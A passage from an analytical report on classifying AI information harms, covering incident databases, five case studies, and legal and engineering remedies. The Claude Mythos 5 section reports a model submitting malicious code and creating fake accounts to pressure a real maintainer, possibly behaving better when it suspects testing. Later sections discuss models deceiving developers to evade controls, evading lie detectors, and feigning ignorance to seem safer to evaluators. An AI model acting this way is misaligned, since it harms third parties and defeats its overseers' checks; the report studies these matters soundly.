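Much of the difference in the middle rows probably arises because the two samples contain different kinds of incidents. The CSET sample has many cases involving Google's, Amazon's and Tesla's products, while the later one includes a great deal of fraud. That is a weaker explanation for the last row, where people marked a quarter of the incidents as unclear and the language model marked hardly any. When Slattery and colleagues applied the MIT scheme to risks described in documents, they too found the intent unclear in about 30 per cent of cases. News stories may be more specific than lists of risks, but the model may also assign an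 intent too readily. Simon Mylius, who built the classification tool, presents it as a proof of concept in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The intentional share also varies between versions, and an undated page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* puts it at 51 per cent.

A third scheme records how sure the annotator is of each label. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the GMF taxonomy, which covers a system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. Annotators mark a label "known" when it is nearly certain to apply and "potential" when it is only more likely than usual. They also link the label to passages in the reports and explain their choice. In the first 41 incidents, slightly more than half of the labels were potential. The taxonomy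 has no label for intent, but the same markers would be useful there, since motive is usually less certain than anything GMF covers.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, treats intent as a spectrum. Between deliberate harm and unforeseeable accidents are cases where a company neglected to consider the consequences, or recklessly ignored obvious ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the company made its decisions, which outsiders rarely do. Hoffmann therefore classifies borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a sensible rule when every case has to be classified, but it means that the count of unintentional incidents includes some that were classified that way only for lack of evidence.

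### Whether people agree about intent

None of these projects reports how often two people agree on the intent of an incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) comes closest, describing a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents using only the reports in the database. Their agreement on the severity of harms was only fair, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the causal scheme, the researchers pooled the answers on entity, intent and timing into one score based on 30 ratings.

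The pooled score could hide a lot of disagreement about intent, because timing is easy to judge. Suppose the reviewers agreed on the timing of all ten incidents, on the entity in eight and on the intent in six. They would have agreed on 24 of 30 ratings, or 80 per cent, even though they disagreed about intent in four of the ten incidents.

The researchers also tested eight language models, and all of them comfortably beat the human score on the causal scheme. But the comparison favoured the models, because the researchers scored the two people against each other and scored each model against the labels the two had settled on after discussion. If two reviewers agree on 70 per cent of ratings and settle each disagreement by adopting one of their two labels, they will match the final labels 85 per cent of the time on average. A model that matched 80 per cent of the final labels would beat the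 human score of 70 per cent but do worse than the average reviewer.

Much larger studies show that classifiers can agree about other things. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and had two language models label them. The models' chance-corrected agreement on the type of risk was 0.88 to 0.90, and on a sample of 100 incidents the stronger model agreed about as well with a person. The study had no label for intent, but some of its risk types depend on it. One covers systems that "inadvertently" spread falsehoods and another covers disinformation campaigns. So classifiers can probably agree on intent when the reports make it obvious, though both models came from Anthropic and may share some tendencies. Intent is less obvious in the five incidents below.

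### A real family and invented murders

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to a *Complaint* (2025) by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, ChatGPT generated a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. In the story, the boys had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and the case had shocked the nation. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb says the age gap in the story was "eerily similar" to the real one.

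The murders are a hallucination on every definition in use. They are false, the model stated them without qualification, and there is no sign that anyone wanted Holmen or anybody else to believe them. The true details make the case difficult. A model inventing a Norwegian crime might well set it in one of the country's largest cities, but it would be unlikely to get the three sons right as well. If the model learned these facts from its training text, its answer both invented a crime and disclosed personal data.

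Part of the answer could then be labelled an information hazard instead. Holmen's hometown and number of children do little harm on their own, but here they help a reader connect the false murder claim to him and make the rest of the answer more believable. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen says that some people think "there is no smoke without fire". The true details were dangerous mainly because of the false claim, so removing either would have helped.

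The full chat history might show where the details came from, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that it isn't available. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was reportedly off, and the outlet couldn't reproduce the answer. If Holmen had mentioned his sons earlier in the chat, the model was using what he had told it. If he hadn't, OpenAI could search its training data for his name. Without the chat history or the results of such a search, the hallucination is known, in the sense of the GMF marker, and the disclosure is only potential.

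It is also unclear whether ChatGPT's answer harmed Holmen's reputation. The OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), an entry in an automated incident monitor, classifies the event as directly causing reputational harm. noyb claims only that the answer deeply troubled Holmen and could harm him if it leaked or if ChatGPT gave it to people in his community. The only person known to have read it before the complaint was Holmen, who knew it was false. The damage to his reputation may therefore have been a near miss, although his distress was real.

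noyb put the matter more strongly in its public statement, *AI hallucinations* (2025), where it accused OpenAI of "knowingly allowing" ChatGPT to produce defamatory results. Its evidence includes OpenAI's own warning that answers may not accurately describe real people. This shows that OpenAI knew some answers about people would be false, but not that it knew about this one. It did learn of this one when Holmen wrote to complain, and noyb alleges that it replied with a template. But noyb also accepts that OpenAI has since released a model that searches the web and is less likely to repeat the story.

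In its complaint, noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer, adjust its model and pay a fine. It argued that Norway should handle the case itself because OpenAI's Dublin branch was mainly a sales office with no real control over the model. The Irish authority has taken the lead instead, and noyb's *Case project* page still listed the complaint as pending in late 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it.

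### Wolf River Electric and the effect of notice

A company's knowledge matters more if the same falsehood keeps appearing after someone has complained. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025. It alleges that when people searched for the company, Google's AI Overviews displayed a statement that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued several solar lenders, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and that its efforts to get Google to correct it failed. Google responded publicly that mistakes can happen with any new technology, and that it acted quickly once it learned of the problem. By the end of 2025, no court had decided who was right.

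The original claim looks like a hallucination. A model summarizing accurate pages about solar lawsuits and about a solar company can easily combine them into a false sentence, much as a model that has read about Leila's car and Max's cat may write that Leila has a cat. Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited made the false claim. If one of them had, this would be an error from a bad source, as in the microscopic bees example.

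If false summaries continue after a complaint, there are three possible explanations. The complaint may not have reached anyone who could act on it, in which case the next false summary is as unintended as the one before. Google may have tried to fix the problem and only partly succeeded, which happens easily because the system writes a new summary for each search, and a correction that works for "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" may not work for "Wolf River Electric complaints". Or someone at Google may have understood the complaint and decided to do nothing.

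Only in the last case is there a serious argument for a label other than hallucination. For Fallis, knowingly leaving a falsehood uncorrected can turn it into disinformation. On definitions that require an intention to mislead, it would still not be disinformation, because Google would gain nothing from people believing this particular claim. It would be tolerating a falsehood, which is different from wanting anyone to accept it. "Unintended" is still accurate in that case, but it leaves out the most important fact, which is that somebody could have stopped the falsehood and knew it. (Courts have their own standards of fault, and these needn't follow the labels.)

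The incident databases handle this badly. Under the CSETv0 definition, the first false summary was an accident because the system did something its owner didn't expect. Once Google had understood a complaint about it, the same summary would count as "deliberate or expected", since Google would have had every reason to expect it. Under Hoffmann's rule, it would remain unintentional until someone produced evidence from inside the company. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in counting an ongoing episode and any later lawsuit as one incident, so the periods before and after notice would normally share one record and one set of labels. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat recurring failures among the field's open problems. In this case, a separate entry for each period would be more informative than a better definition of intent.

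Choosing among the three possibilities would require Google's dated records of the complaints it received, the changes it made, and the summaries it showed afterwards. Screenshots from customers can show that the claim was still appearing, but not who at Google knew.

### Accurate information and encouragement in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. They allege that over several months ChatGPT gave him information about ways to end his life, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply that November, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use. The case had not gone to trial by the end of the year.

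The allegations describe two separate kinds of harm. If ChatGPT gave him accurate information that made it easier to harm himself, that was an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. This is true even if the information was available elsewhere, as long as ChatGPT made it easier to find or use.

The alleged encouragement doesn't fit any of the three categories. A sentence that urges someone to do something, or approves of a plan, isn't true or false in the way a medical claim is. Bostrom excludes harm from commands for a similar reason, and encouragement resembles a command in that it does harm without informing anyone. The chatbot that told a fictitious patient to commit suicide, which Weidinger and colleagues classified as misinformation, raised the same problem, because neither correcting nor withholding facts would have made its answer safe.

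Some of the alleged conversation might still count as misleading. The Raines say that ChatGPT presented itself as a confidant that understood their son better than his family did. If he believed that, he was wrong, and the belief may have been more dangerous than any fact he learned. Such behaviour would be closest to sycophancy. In an amended complaint, the parents also allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm to keep people using ChatGPT. If a court accepted this, it would be evidence about OpenAI's responsibility, but it wouldn't make the conversations disinformation, because trying to hold people's attention is different from trying to mislead them.

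Public counts of such cases tend to blur these differences. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers define exactly what they want to count before they search a database. Their worked example is the number of conversations with users in the United States in which chatbots "encourage, or fail to discourage" suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This count combines active encouragement with a failure to respond well, and leaves out accurate information. A chatbot that repeatedly recommended a helpline but also supplied dangerous facts might not be counted, while one that just changed the subject would be. The count is reasonable for their purpose of tracking a broad trend, but it would be a poor guide to what happened in a particular case.

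Both sides' accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and also say harmful things. Deciding between the labels requires the complete conversations in order, including what ChatGPT said just before and after each recommendation. OpenAI has given the court transcripts under seal, so the public has mostly seen passages that one side selected. OpenAI's records of which messages its safety systems flagged would also help, though they would be better evidence of what the company could have noticed than of what its model was doing.

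### Voting answers that were wrong or out of date

In October 2026, a month before the US midterm elections, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about the practical details of voting. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported that 14 per cent of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged 7 or 8 per cent, so the overall figure describes few of the chatbots well.

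From a voter's point of view, it makes sense to count wrong and outdated answers together. Suppose a state moves its registration deadline from ten days before an election to fifteen. A chatbot that gives the old deadline and one that makes up a ten-day deadline will both cause the voter to register too late. Both answers are hallucinations if the chatbot presents them as current.

The combined figure is much less useful to the company that has to fix the errors. The company can correct old deadlines by giving the chatbot newer information, but to stop it inventing deadlines, the company has to make it more cautious. Outdated information, rather than hallucination, could well explain some unknown part of the 14 per cent. A chatbot may also have found the right page and misread it, which neither change would prevent.

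Nothing in the reported results suggests that anyone meant to mislead these voters. The errors could still be disinformation if someone had planted false voting rules where chatbots would find them, as the Pravda network may have done with stories about Ukraine. In that case, several chatbots would probably give the same wrong rule and cite the same pages. Matching errors alone wouldn't prove that someone had planted the rule, because several chatbots could also repeat the same outdated deadline from their training data.

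With the individual answers the testers collected, someone could sort most of the errors by comparing each wrong answer with the state's rules from earlier elections. An answer that exactly matches an old rule is probably outdated, while one that was never correct in that state has some other cause. The testers would also need to record whether the chatbot searched the web and which pages it used.

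The two sides also dispute how the test was run. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, inactive safeguards don't explain much of Claude's error rate. Microsoft said it has since improved Copilot's answers about elections, so Copilot's October figure may already be out of date too.

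### Claude Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

The last incident is the only one of the five in which the model itself may have been trying to deceive someone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says that no harm resulted.

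The accounts were obviously false, because the people they represented didn't exist. They also could have worked only by deceiving someone, since a maintainer who knew that one program was behind them all would have had no reason to feel pressured. This is good evidence of deception in the strict sense, because the maintainer's false belief would have served the model's aim. Anthropic reached a similar verdict in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

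The best rival explanation is that the model thought it was in an exercise and that the maintainer was part of it. Poker players deceive each other when they bluff, but nobody calls them dishonest. The institute tested this explanation by rerunning the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said the attack would be harmful.

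This weakens the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out. The model may have assumed from the start that the maintainer was real, it may have acted the same way whether or not this was true, or it may have disbelieved the statement and taken it as part of the exercise. Any of these would leave the attack rate unchanged. The model's separate answer shows that it could recognise the harm, but not that it was thinking of a real person while it created the accounts.

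Later models make the question harder to answer. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested. They may have become more honest, or they may behave better when they suspect they are being watched. The replays show only how the model behaves on average. The most useful evidence from the original run would be what the model wrote in its reasoning when it created the first account, along with any sign in its internal states of whether it took the maintainer to be real. Both bear directly on the point in dispute, though neither would be conclusive.

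The existing schemes differ more on this incident than on any of the others. In the MIT scheme, an AI system can be the main cause of an intentional harm, so the fake accounts could be recorded as intentional. Hoffmann divides intentional harm into systems designed to do harm, misuse by a user, and attacks on AI systems. Each of these requires a person who means harm, and the institute's testers apparently meant none, so the fake accounts would have to go under "AI failures", next to ordinary errors and malfunctions. That description is fair from the point of view of Anthropic, which didn't want its model to do this, but it would be misleading from the point of view of the maintainer, who was the target of a plan.

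## What depends on the label in law and engineering

Whether a database lists the fake accounts as intentional harm or AI failure probably makes little difference to the maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 tried to pressure. Classification matters more when a law requires somebody to report an incident or pay for it, or when engineers have to decide what to change. Laws and official guidance contain categories much like information hazards, hallucination and disinformation, but with different boundaries.

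### Official definitions

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on generative AI in July 2024, titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which lists 12 categories of risk. One of them, "confabulation", is close to hallucination. It covers false content that a system presents confidently, as well as answers that contradict the prompt or the system's own earlier statements.

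NIST doesn't give information hazards a category of their own. It puts knowledge that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons under one heading, personal information under "data privacy", and trade secrets under intellectual property. Data privacy also includes mistaken inferences about a person, because NIST recognises that these can do harm too, although Bostrom's truth condition would separate them from correct ones. Encouragement to self-harm, which doesn't fit any of this report's three kinds of harm, comes under dangerous and violent content.

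A further category, "information integrity", covers both misinformation, which NIST treats as unintentional, and disinformation, which requires "explicit intent to deceive or cause harm to others". Either aim is enough, so someone who lies for a kind reason can spread disinformation. In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could also group the risks into malfunction, misuse and effects on society. It puts information integrity under misuse, although unintentional misinformation isn't misuse. NIST has no category for a model that deceives people to serve its own aim, presumably because it left out risks it considered speculative in 2024.

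The word "misinformation" has since become a political problem for NIST. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the general framework that the 2024 guidance accompanies, according to a notice on the framework. In 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the revision as under way and listed the 2024 guidance. The government is still interested in preventing false answers, and an executive order accompanying the plan requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

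*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's latest work on incidents, announces a report on managing what the agency calls "super intelligence" incidents. The report covers cyberattacks on the systems themselves and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. These categories mostly don't depend on whether a model's output is true. Using a model to spread propaganda would be misuse, and inventing someone's birthday would be a malfunction, but a leaked diagnosis could result from either.

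The EU defines disinformation as false or misleading content that may cause public harm and that someone spreads with "an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, trace this definition to a European Commission plan from 2020. It is broader than most of the philosophers' definitions because an intention to secure gain is enough, without an intention to deceive. A website that invents stories for advertising revenue qualifies even if its owner doesn't care whether anyone believes them. Read literally, the definition could even cover a satirical story in The Onion if the story might cause public harm.

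The same plan defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share "without harmful intent". A political leader who tells a noble lie might therefore spread misinformation and disinformation at once. A hallucination in a private chat fits neither definition well, since nobody has shared it yet.

Other laws depend mainly on the harm caused. Sidhu and colleagues quote the EU AI Act, which defines a "serious incident" as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline for reporting is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 otherwise. The definition excludes near misses and treats a death from a chatbot's wrong dosage the same as a death from its correct recipe for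 poison.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is unusual because one of its clauses depends on deception by a model. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty applies even if nobody has been harmed. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition.

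The clause is narrow. It would not cover Mythos 5's fake accounts, which targeted a stranger rather than Anthropic, or the imagined recruitment agent, which deceives a hiring manager. The words "to subvert" also seem to require that the deception serve a purpose. A developer may therefore have 15 days to judge a model's aims, which researchers find hard to establish even after months of work. A cautious developer could report any suspected deception, but some of those reports would then describe innocent errors.

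| Official term | Must content be false or misleading? | Is an aim required? | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation (NIST) | Usually | No | No |
| Disinformation (NIST) | Yes | Yes, to deceive or to harm | No |
| Disinformation (EU) | Yes | Yes, to deceive or to gain | No, but public harm must be possible |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | No | No | Yes |
| Deceptive techniques (SB 53) | The model must deceive its developer | Apparently, to subvert controls | No, but catastrophic risk must rise |

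### When fault matters and when accuracy is enough

Defamation law protects people's reputations against false statements. If Anna Berg really had treatment for addiction, she would generally have no defamation claim over a chatbot's sentence saying so, however much it damaged her career. If the sentence is false, she would usually have to prove fault in the United States. A private person typically has to prove at least negligence, and a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. These rules are awkward to apply to a chatbot because nobody at the company wrote or saw the sentence.

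In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The court found, among other things, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or knew the statement was false, and that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. A company is therefore not necessarily liable when its model hallucinates a false claim about a real person.

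In a German case, Google's liability depended on notice. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its autocomplete function suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after his name. He lost in two courts before winning in the Federal Court of Justice in 2013. As Wachter and colleagues explain, the court held that the suggestions were Google's own, since its software had produced them, and that users would expect them to have some connection with the man. Google didn't have to filter out falsehoods in advance, but once someone told it about an infringement, it had to prevent similar ones. On that approach, the most important date in a case like Wolf River Electric's would be the day Google learned of the false claim.

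Carelessness can also be enough for liability if someone relies on a wrong answer and loses money. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) mentions an airline passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told that he could claim a discount after flying. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation, which didn't require him to show that anyone had meant to mislead him.

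Data protection law can apply without such proof. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. noyb's complaint relies on this rule, so noyb doesn't have to prove that OpenAI wanted to harm Holmen or that anyone believed the murder story. Li and colleagues show that regulators in Britain, Belgium, Sweden and the EU institutions have made accuracy central to their advice on AI. The Swedish authority, for example, recommends supplying models with reference documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. However, the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that regulators can fine an organisation only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

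Accuracy isn't a complete defence under the GDPR, however. An organisation also needs a lawful reason to process personal data, and the rules for health data are especially strict. Anna could therefore complain about the sentence whether it was true or false. Defamation law separates her hallucination case from her information hazard case, while data protection law covers both. The difference under data protection law is mainly in the remedy, since she would want a false claim corrected but a true one erased.

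### A proposed duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute think existing law misses a large class of errors they call *careless speech*. An answer to a factual question counts if an average user would take it as reliable but it shows too little care for the truth. It may contain a falsehood, leave out vital context, present one school of thought as the only one, hide uncertainty or cite a source that doesn't support it. The error doesn't have to be intentional. The accurate but misleading summary of Anna's career would count because it leaves out her years of sober work.

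One of their examples is a ChatGPT biography that gave the wrong birthplace for one of the researchers. In another, they asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He never had been, but Bing invented a scandal and linked to an article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. They worry most about errors that only an expert would notice. One such error does little damage, but many readers may form slightly wrong beliefs, and later models may learn from earlier models' mistakes. Common views may also crowd out rare ones. Like pollution, this harm could be serious for a society even if no one person has a good reason to sue.

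They searched EU law for a duty that might cover it. Journalists, scientists and advertisers have some duties concerning truth, but there is no general duty to tell the truth, and the European Court of Human Rights has not recognised a right to be free of false content. The Digital Services Act also did not fit well, they argued, because it regulates services that carry other people's content, whereas a chatbot produces its own. A social network that adds a chatbot might lose the legal protection given to neutral hosts, but it still wouldn't have a general duty to correct wrong answers. The product liability rules they examined covered losses such as injury and damaged property. A proposed directive on AI liability would have required proof of fault and causation, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

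They therefore propose a new legal duty for companies to minimise careless speech. Companies would have to take steps to align their models with reliable sources, represent a range of views, report publicly on how they do this and involve the public in decisions about contentious topics. The duty covers how companies design their systems and does not require every answer to be true. Its main attraction is that a regulator could enforce it before anyone is harmed, without having to prove intent by the company or the model.

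Deciding what counts as careless is harder. Wachter and colleagues want no single body to decide what is true, and they accept that people can justifiably disagree about whether an answer is careless speech. That makes carelessness much harder to judge in an answer about the causes of a war than in one about a person's birthplace. Representing many views can also mislead people, as in Simion's example of a journalist who reports every slight disagreement about vaccines. Wachter and colleagues call for plurality mainly where a debate is well established, but somebody still has to decide which debates meet that standard. In the United States, a general duty of this kind would probably also face a First Amendment challenge.

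The proposal may be technically easier to carry out than it suggests. It argues that eliminating hallucinations before release would require checking a model against an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge. But a model doesn't need to know everything if it can decline to answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A regulator could begin by requiring companies to publish how often their models answer factual questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. This would not cover misleading truths, but it would cover a large part of the problem without requiring anyone to settle disputed history.

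### Remedies for each kind of harm

Engineers have less use for a theory of fault than for a guide to what they should change. Each kind of harm has its own usual remedies, and each remedy depends on someone being able to recognise the problem:

| Problem | Main remedies | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from true content | Refusing to answer, or removing the knowledge | Knowing which content is dangerous |
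| Hallucination | Better sources, or declining to answer | Detecting missing or doubtful knowledge |
| Disinformation by people | Closing accounts, or showing where content came from | Linking content to the people behind it |
| Lies by a model | Training for honesty | Detecting when a model contradicts what it believes |

Refusals are fairly easy to adjust, but they leave the knowledge in the model. NIST notes that users may still get harmful content with new or less explicit prompts. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training text or use further training to remove it from the model. Either method also takes the knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers, and does little about private facts that a model can infer.

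To reduce hallucinations, developers can give a model documents to consult or reward it for declining to answer when it is unsure, for instance with a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers. Neither would help prevent the recruitment agent's lie, because the agent already has Anna's file.

Closing accounts works against propagandists even if their individual requests look innocent. But they can open new accounts, or switch to an open model that runs on their own computers, where no company can ban them. Provenance records, which show where content came from, are meant to help readers judge it for themselves. The EU AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, but as Wachter and colleagues observe, such a label doesn't show whether the content is true. The schools in Peru that reportedly received a fake official email needed to know that it didn't come from Lima's education directorate,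 whether a person or a model had written it.

If developers train a model for honesty by rewarding it whenever a lie detector finds nothing wrong, the model may learn to stop lying, or to lie in ways that the detector misses. Its score would improve in both cases, so developers need some evidence that they haven't used in training, such as whether the model still contradicts its apparent beliefs in new situations.

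### Where the remedies conflict

Improving a model's accuracy is good for most users but can make information hazards worse. A developer who fixes errors in the DNA sequences a model writes for honest biologists also fixes them for anyone trying to make a weapon. Greater accuracy therefore makes refusals more important, at least on dangerous subjects.

Li and colleagues describe a second drawback, which they call the accuracy paradox. As a model becomes more accurate, people may trust it more and check it less. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong and its users catch 70 per cent of the errors, so that 3 in every 100 answers mislead somebody. If a better model gets only 4 per cent wrong, but its users check less and catch only 10 per cent of the errors, then 3.6 in every 100 answers mislead somebody.

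These numbers are invented, and the paradox disappears once the better model's error rate falls below 3 per cent, because it then misleads fewer people than the old one even if nobody checks its answers. Li and colleagues want developers to pursue other aims alongside greater accuracy, such as showing uncertainty and helping users judge answers for themselves. That seems sensible, particularly while models still make enough mistakes to be worth checking.

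Web access lets a chatbot correct an old voting deadline or supply a fact that the model never learned, but it also exposes the model to pages that someone has planted, as the Pravda articles showed. A company can limit searches to trusted sites, which will protect users better but leave more questions unanswered. The best choice may depend on the subject, since a few official sites are enough for voting rules but are little help in finding a local restaurant.

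Secrecy can also conflict with honesty. If someone asks for the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, a model that has it can refuse openly, falsely answer "I don't know" or deliberately give a wrong sequence. The last two responses protect the secret by deceiving the user. They also undermine the main remedy for hallucination, because "I don't know" is useful only if people can rely on it. A model that gives that answer falsely about dangerous subjects may also appear safer to evaluators than it is. But if developers have removed the knowledge from the model, "I don't know" is an honest answer.

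Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be transparent when it declines a request, though it needn't always give its reasons, and presenting a deliberately weakened answer as complete is a form of dishonesty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, similarly let a model withhold restricted information but not make false statements to hide it, unless the user had asked it to.

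Openly refusing to answer can still reveal information. If a chatbot refuses to discuss Anna's medical history but says that her colleagues have never had treatment for addiction, the hiring manager will conclude that Anna has. To keep the secret without lying, the model has to refuse such questions about everyone, which means withholding some harmless answers. Governments do something similar when they neither confirm nor deny a report.

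Finding out what users intend conflicts with protecting their privacy. To catch propagandists, a company has to compare many conversations and keep them long enough to see a pattern. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging users' data for monitoring raises privacy concerns, and that replacing names with codes may not be enough. The Reddit experiment by Khan and colleagues shows why, since their system inferred people's age and sex from comments that didn't mention either. A company's safety logs can therefore become an information hazard themselves, especially if people have told the chatbot things they wouldn't post on Reddit.

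Companies can reduce this burden by keeping logs for less time, or by examining them closely only after a warning sign. They can also make it easier for people to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But reporting works best when someone notices the harm, and the readers of a successful influence operation usually don't.

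### Whether to merge the categories

Because intentions are hard to establish, some people would rather classify misleading output by its effects. This would put hallucination, disinformation and lies by a model into one category, as Shi and colleagues' effect-based definition of deception largely does. Information hazards would remain separate, since a correct recipe for poison doesn't mislead anyone.

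One argument for merging the categories is that the harm to the audience can be the same whatever the cause. A voter who misses a registration deadline loses the vote whether the chatbot guessed the date, repeated a planted page or lied. Intent is also hard to prove. xAI never publicly named whoever changed Grok's instructions, and researchers still disagree about whether models have intentions. A rule that depends on intent may even reward a company for not investigating, and it lets propagandists excuse themselves by claiming that their software hallucinated. Holding the company or the propagandist responsible regardless of intent would remove that excuse.

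Two errors can have the same effect on one voter but very different effects on an election. If a chatbot gets deadlines wrong at random, every party will probably lose some votes. But someone who plants false deadlines can target the districts where they will do the most damage. Counting wrong answers would not distinguish these two threats.

Supporters of merging can answer that accidental errors aren't always random. NIST warns that when many organisations rely on the same model, they may all fail in the same way. One outdated deadline could mislead new voters across a state, and hurt whichever party they favour, without anybody planning it. This is a good answer about the size of the harm, but it doesn't address what happens after the company corrects the error.

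The argument for keeping the categories separate is that they differ in their causes, warning signs and remedies. A model that is guessing often changes its answer when someone rewords the question, while one that is lying should change its answer when the lie stops being useful. An influence operation may be detectable from how its accounts behave, even if every post looks ordinary. A company that recorded all of these only as "misleading output" would know it had a problem but not where to start fixing it.

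The strongest objection to this argument is that the causes shouldn't be divided by intention. To fix wrong answers about voting, engineers need to know whether the chatbot found an old page, misread a current one, or found nothing and guessed. The word "hallucination" can cover all three. A page planted to deceive and one whose author made an honest mistake may also need the same correction. If the purpose is to find remedies, it would seem better to classify errors by mechanism and ignore intention.

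Whether a repair lasts depends on the aim behind a false claim as well as the mechanism that produced it. A sincere webmaster will probably leave a corrected page alone, while the Pravda network can publish the same claim elsewhere. Similarly, a model that has learned not to tell one lie may tell another if it still has the aim that the first one served. Engineers can use this difference without proving intent, by fixing the error and watching whether a new one appears that serves the same purpose. A court would need much better evidence to decide whether to punish someone.
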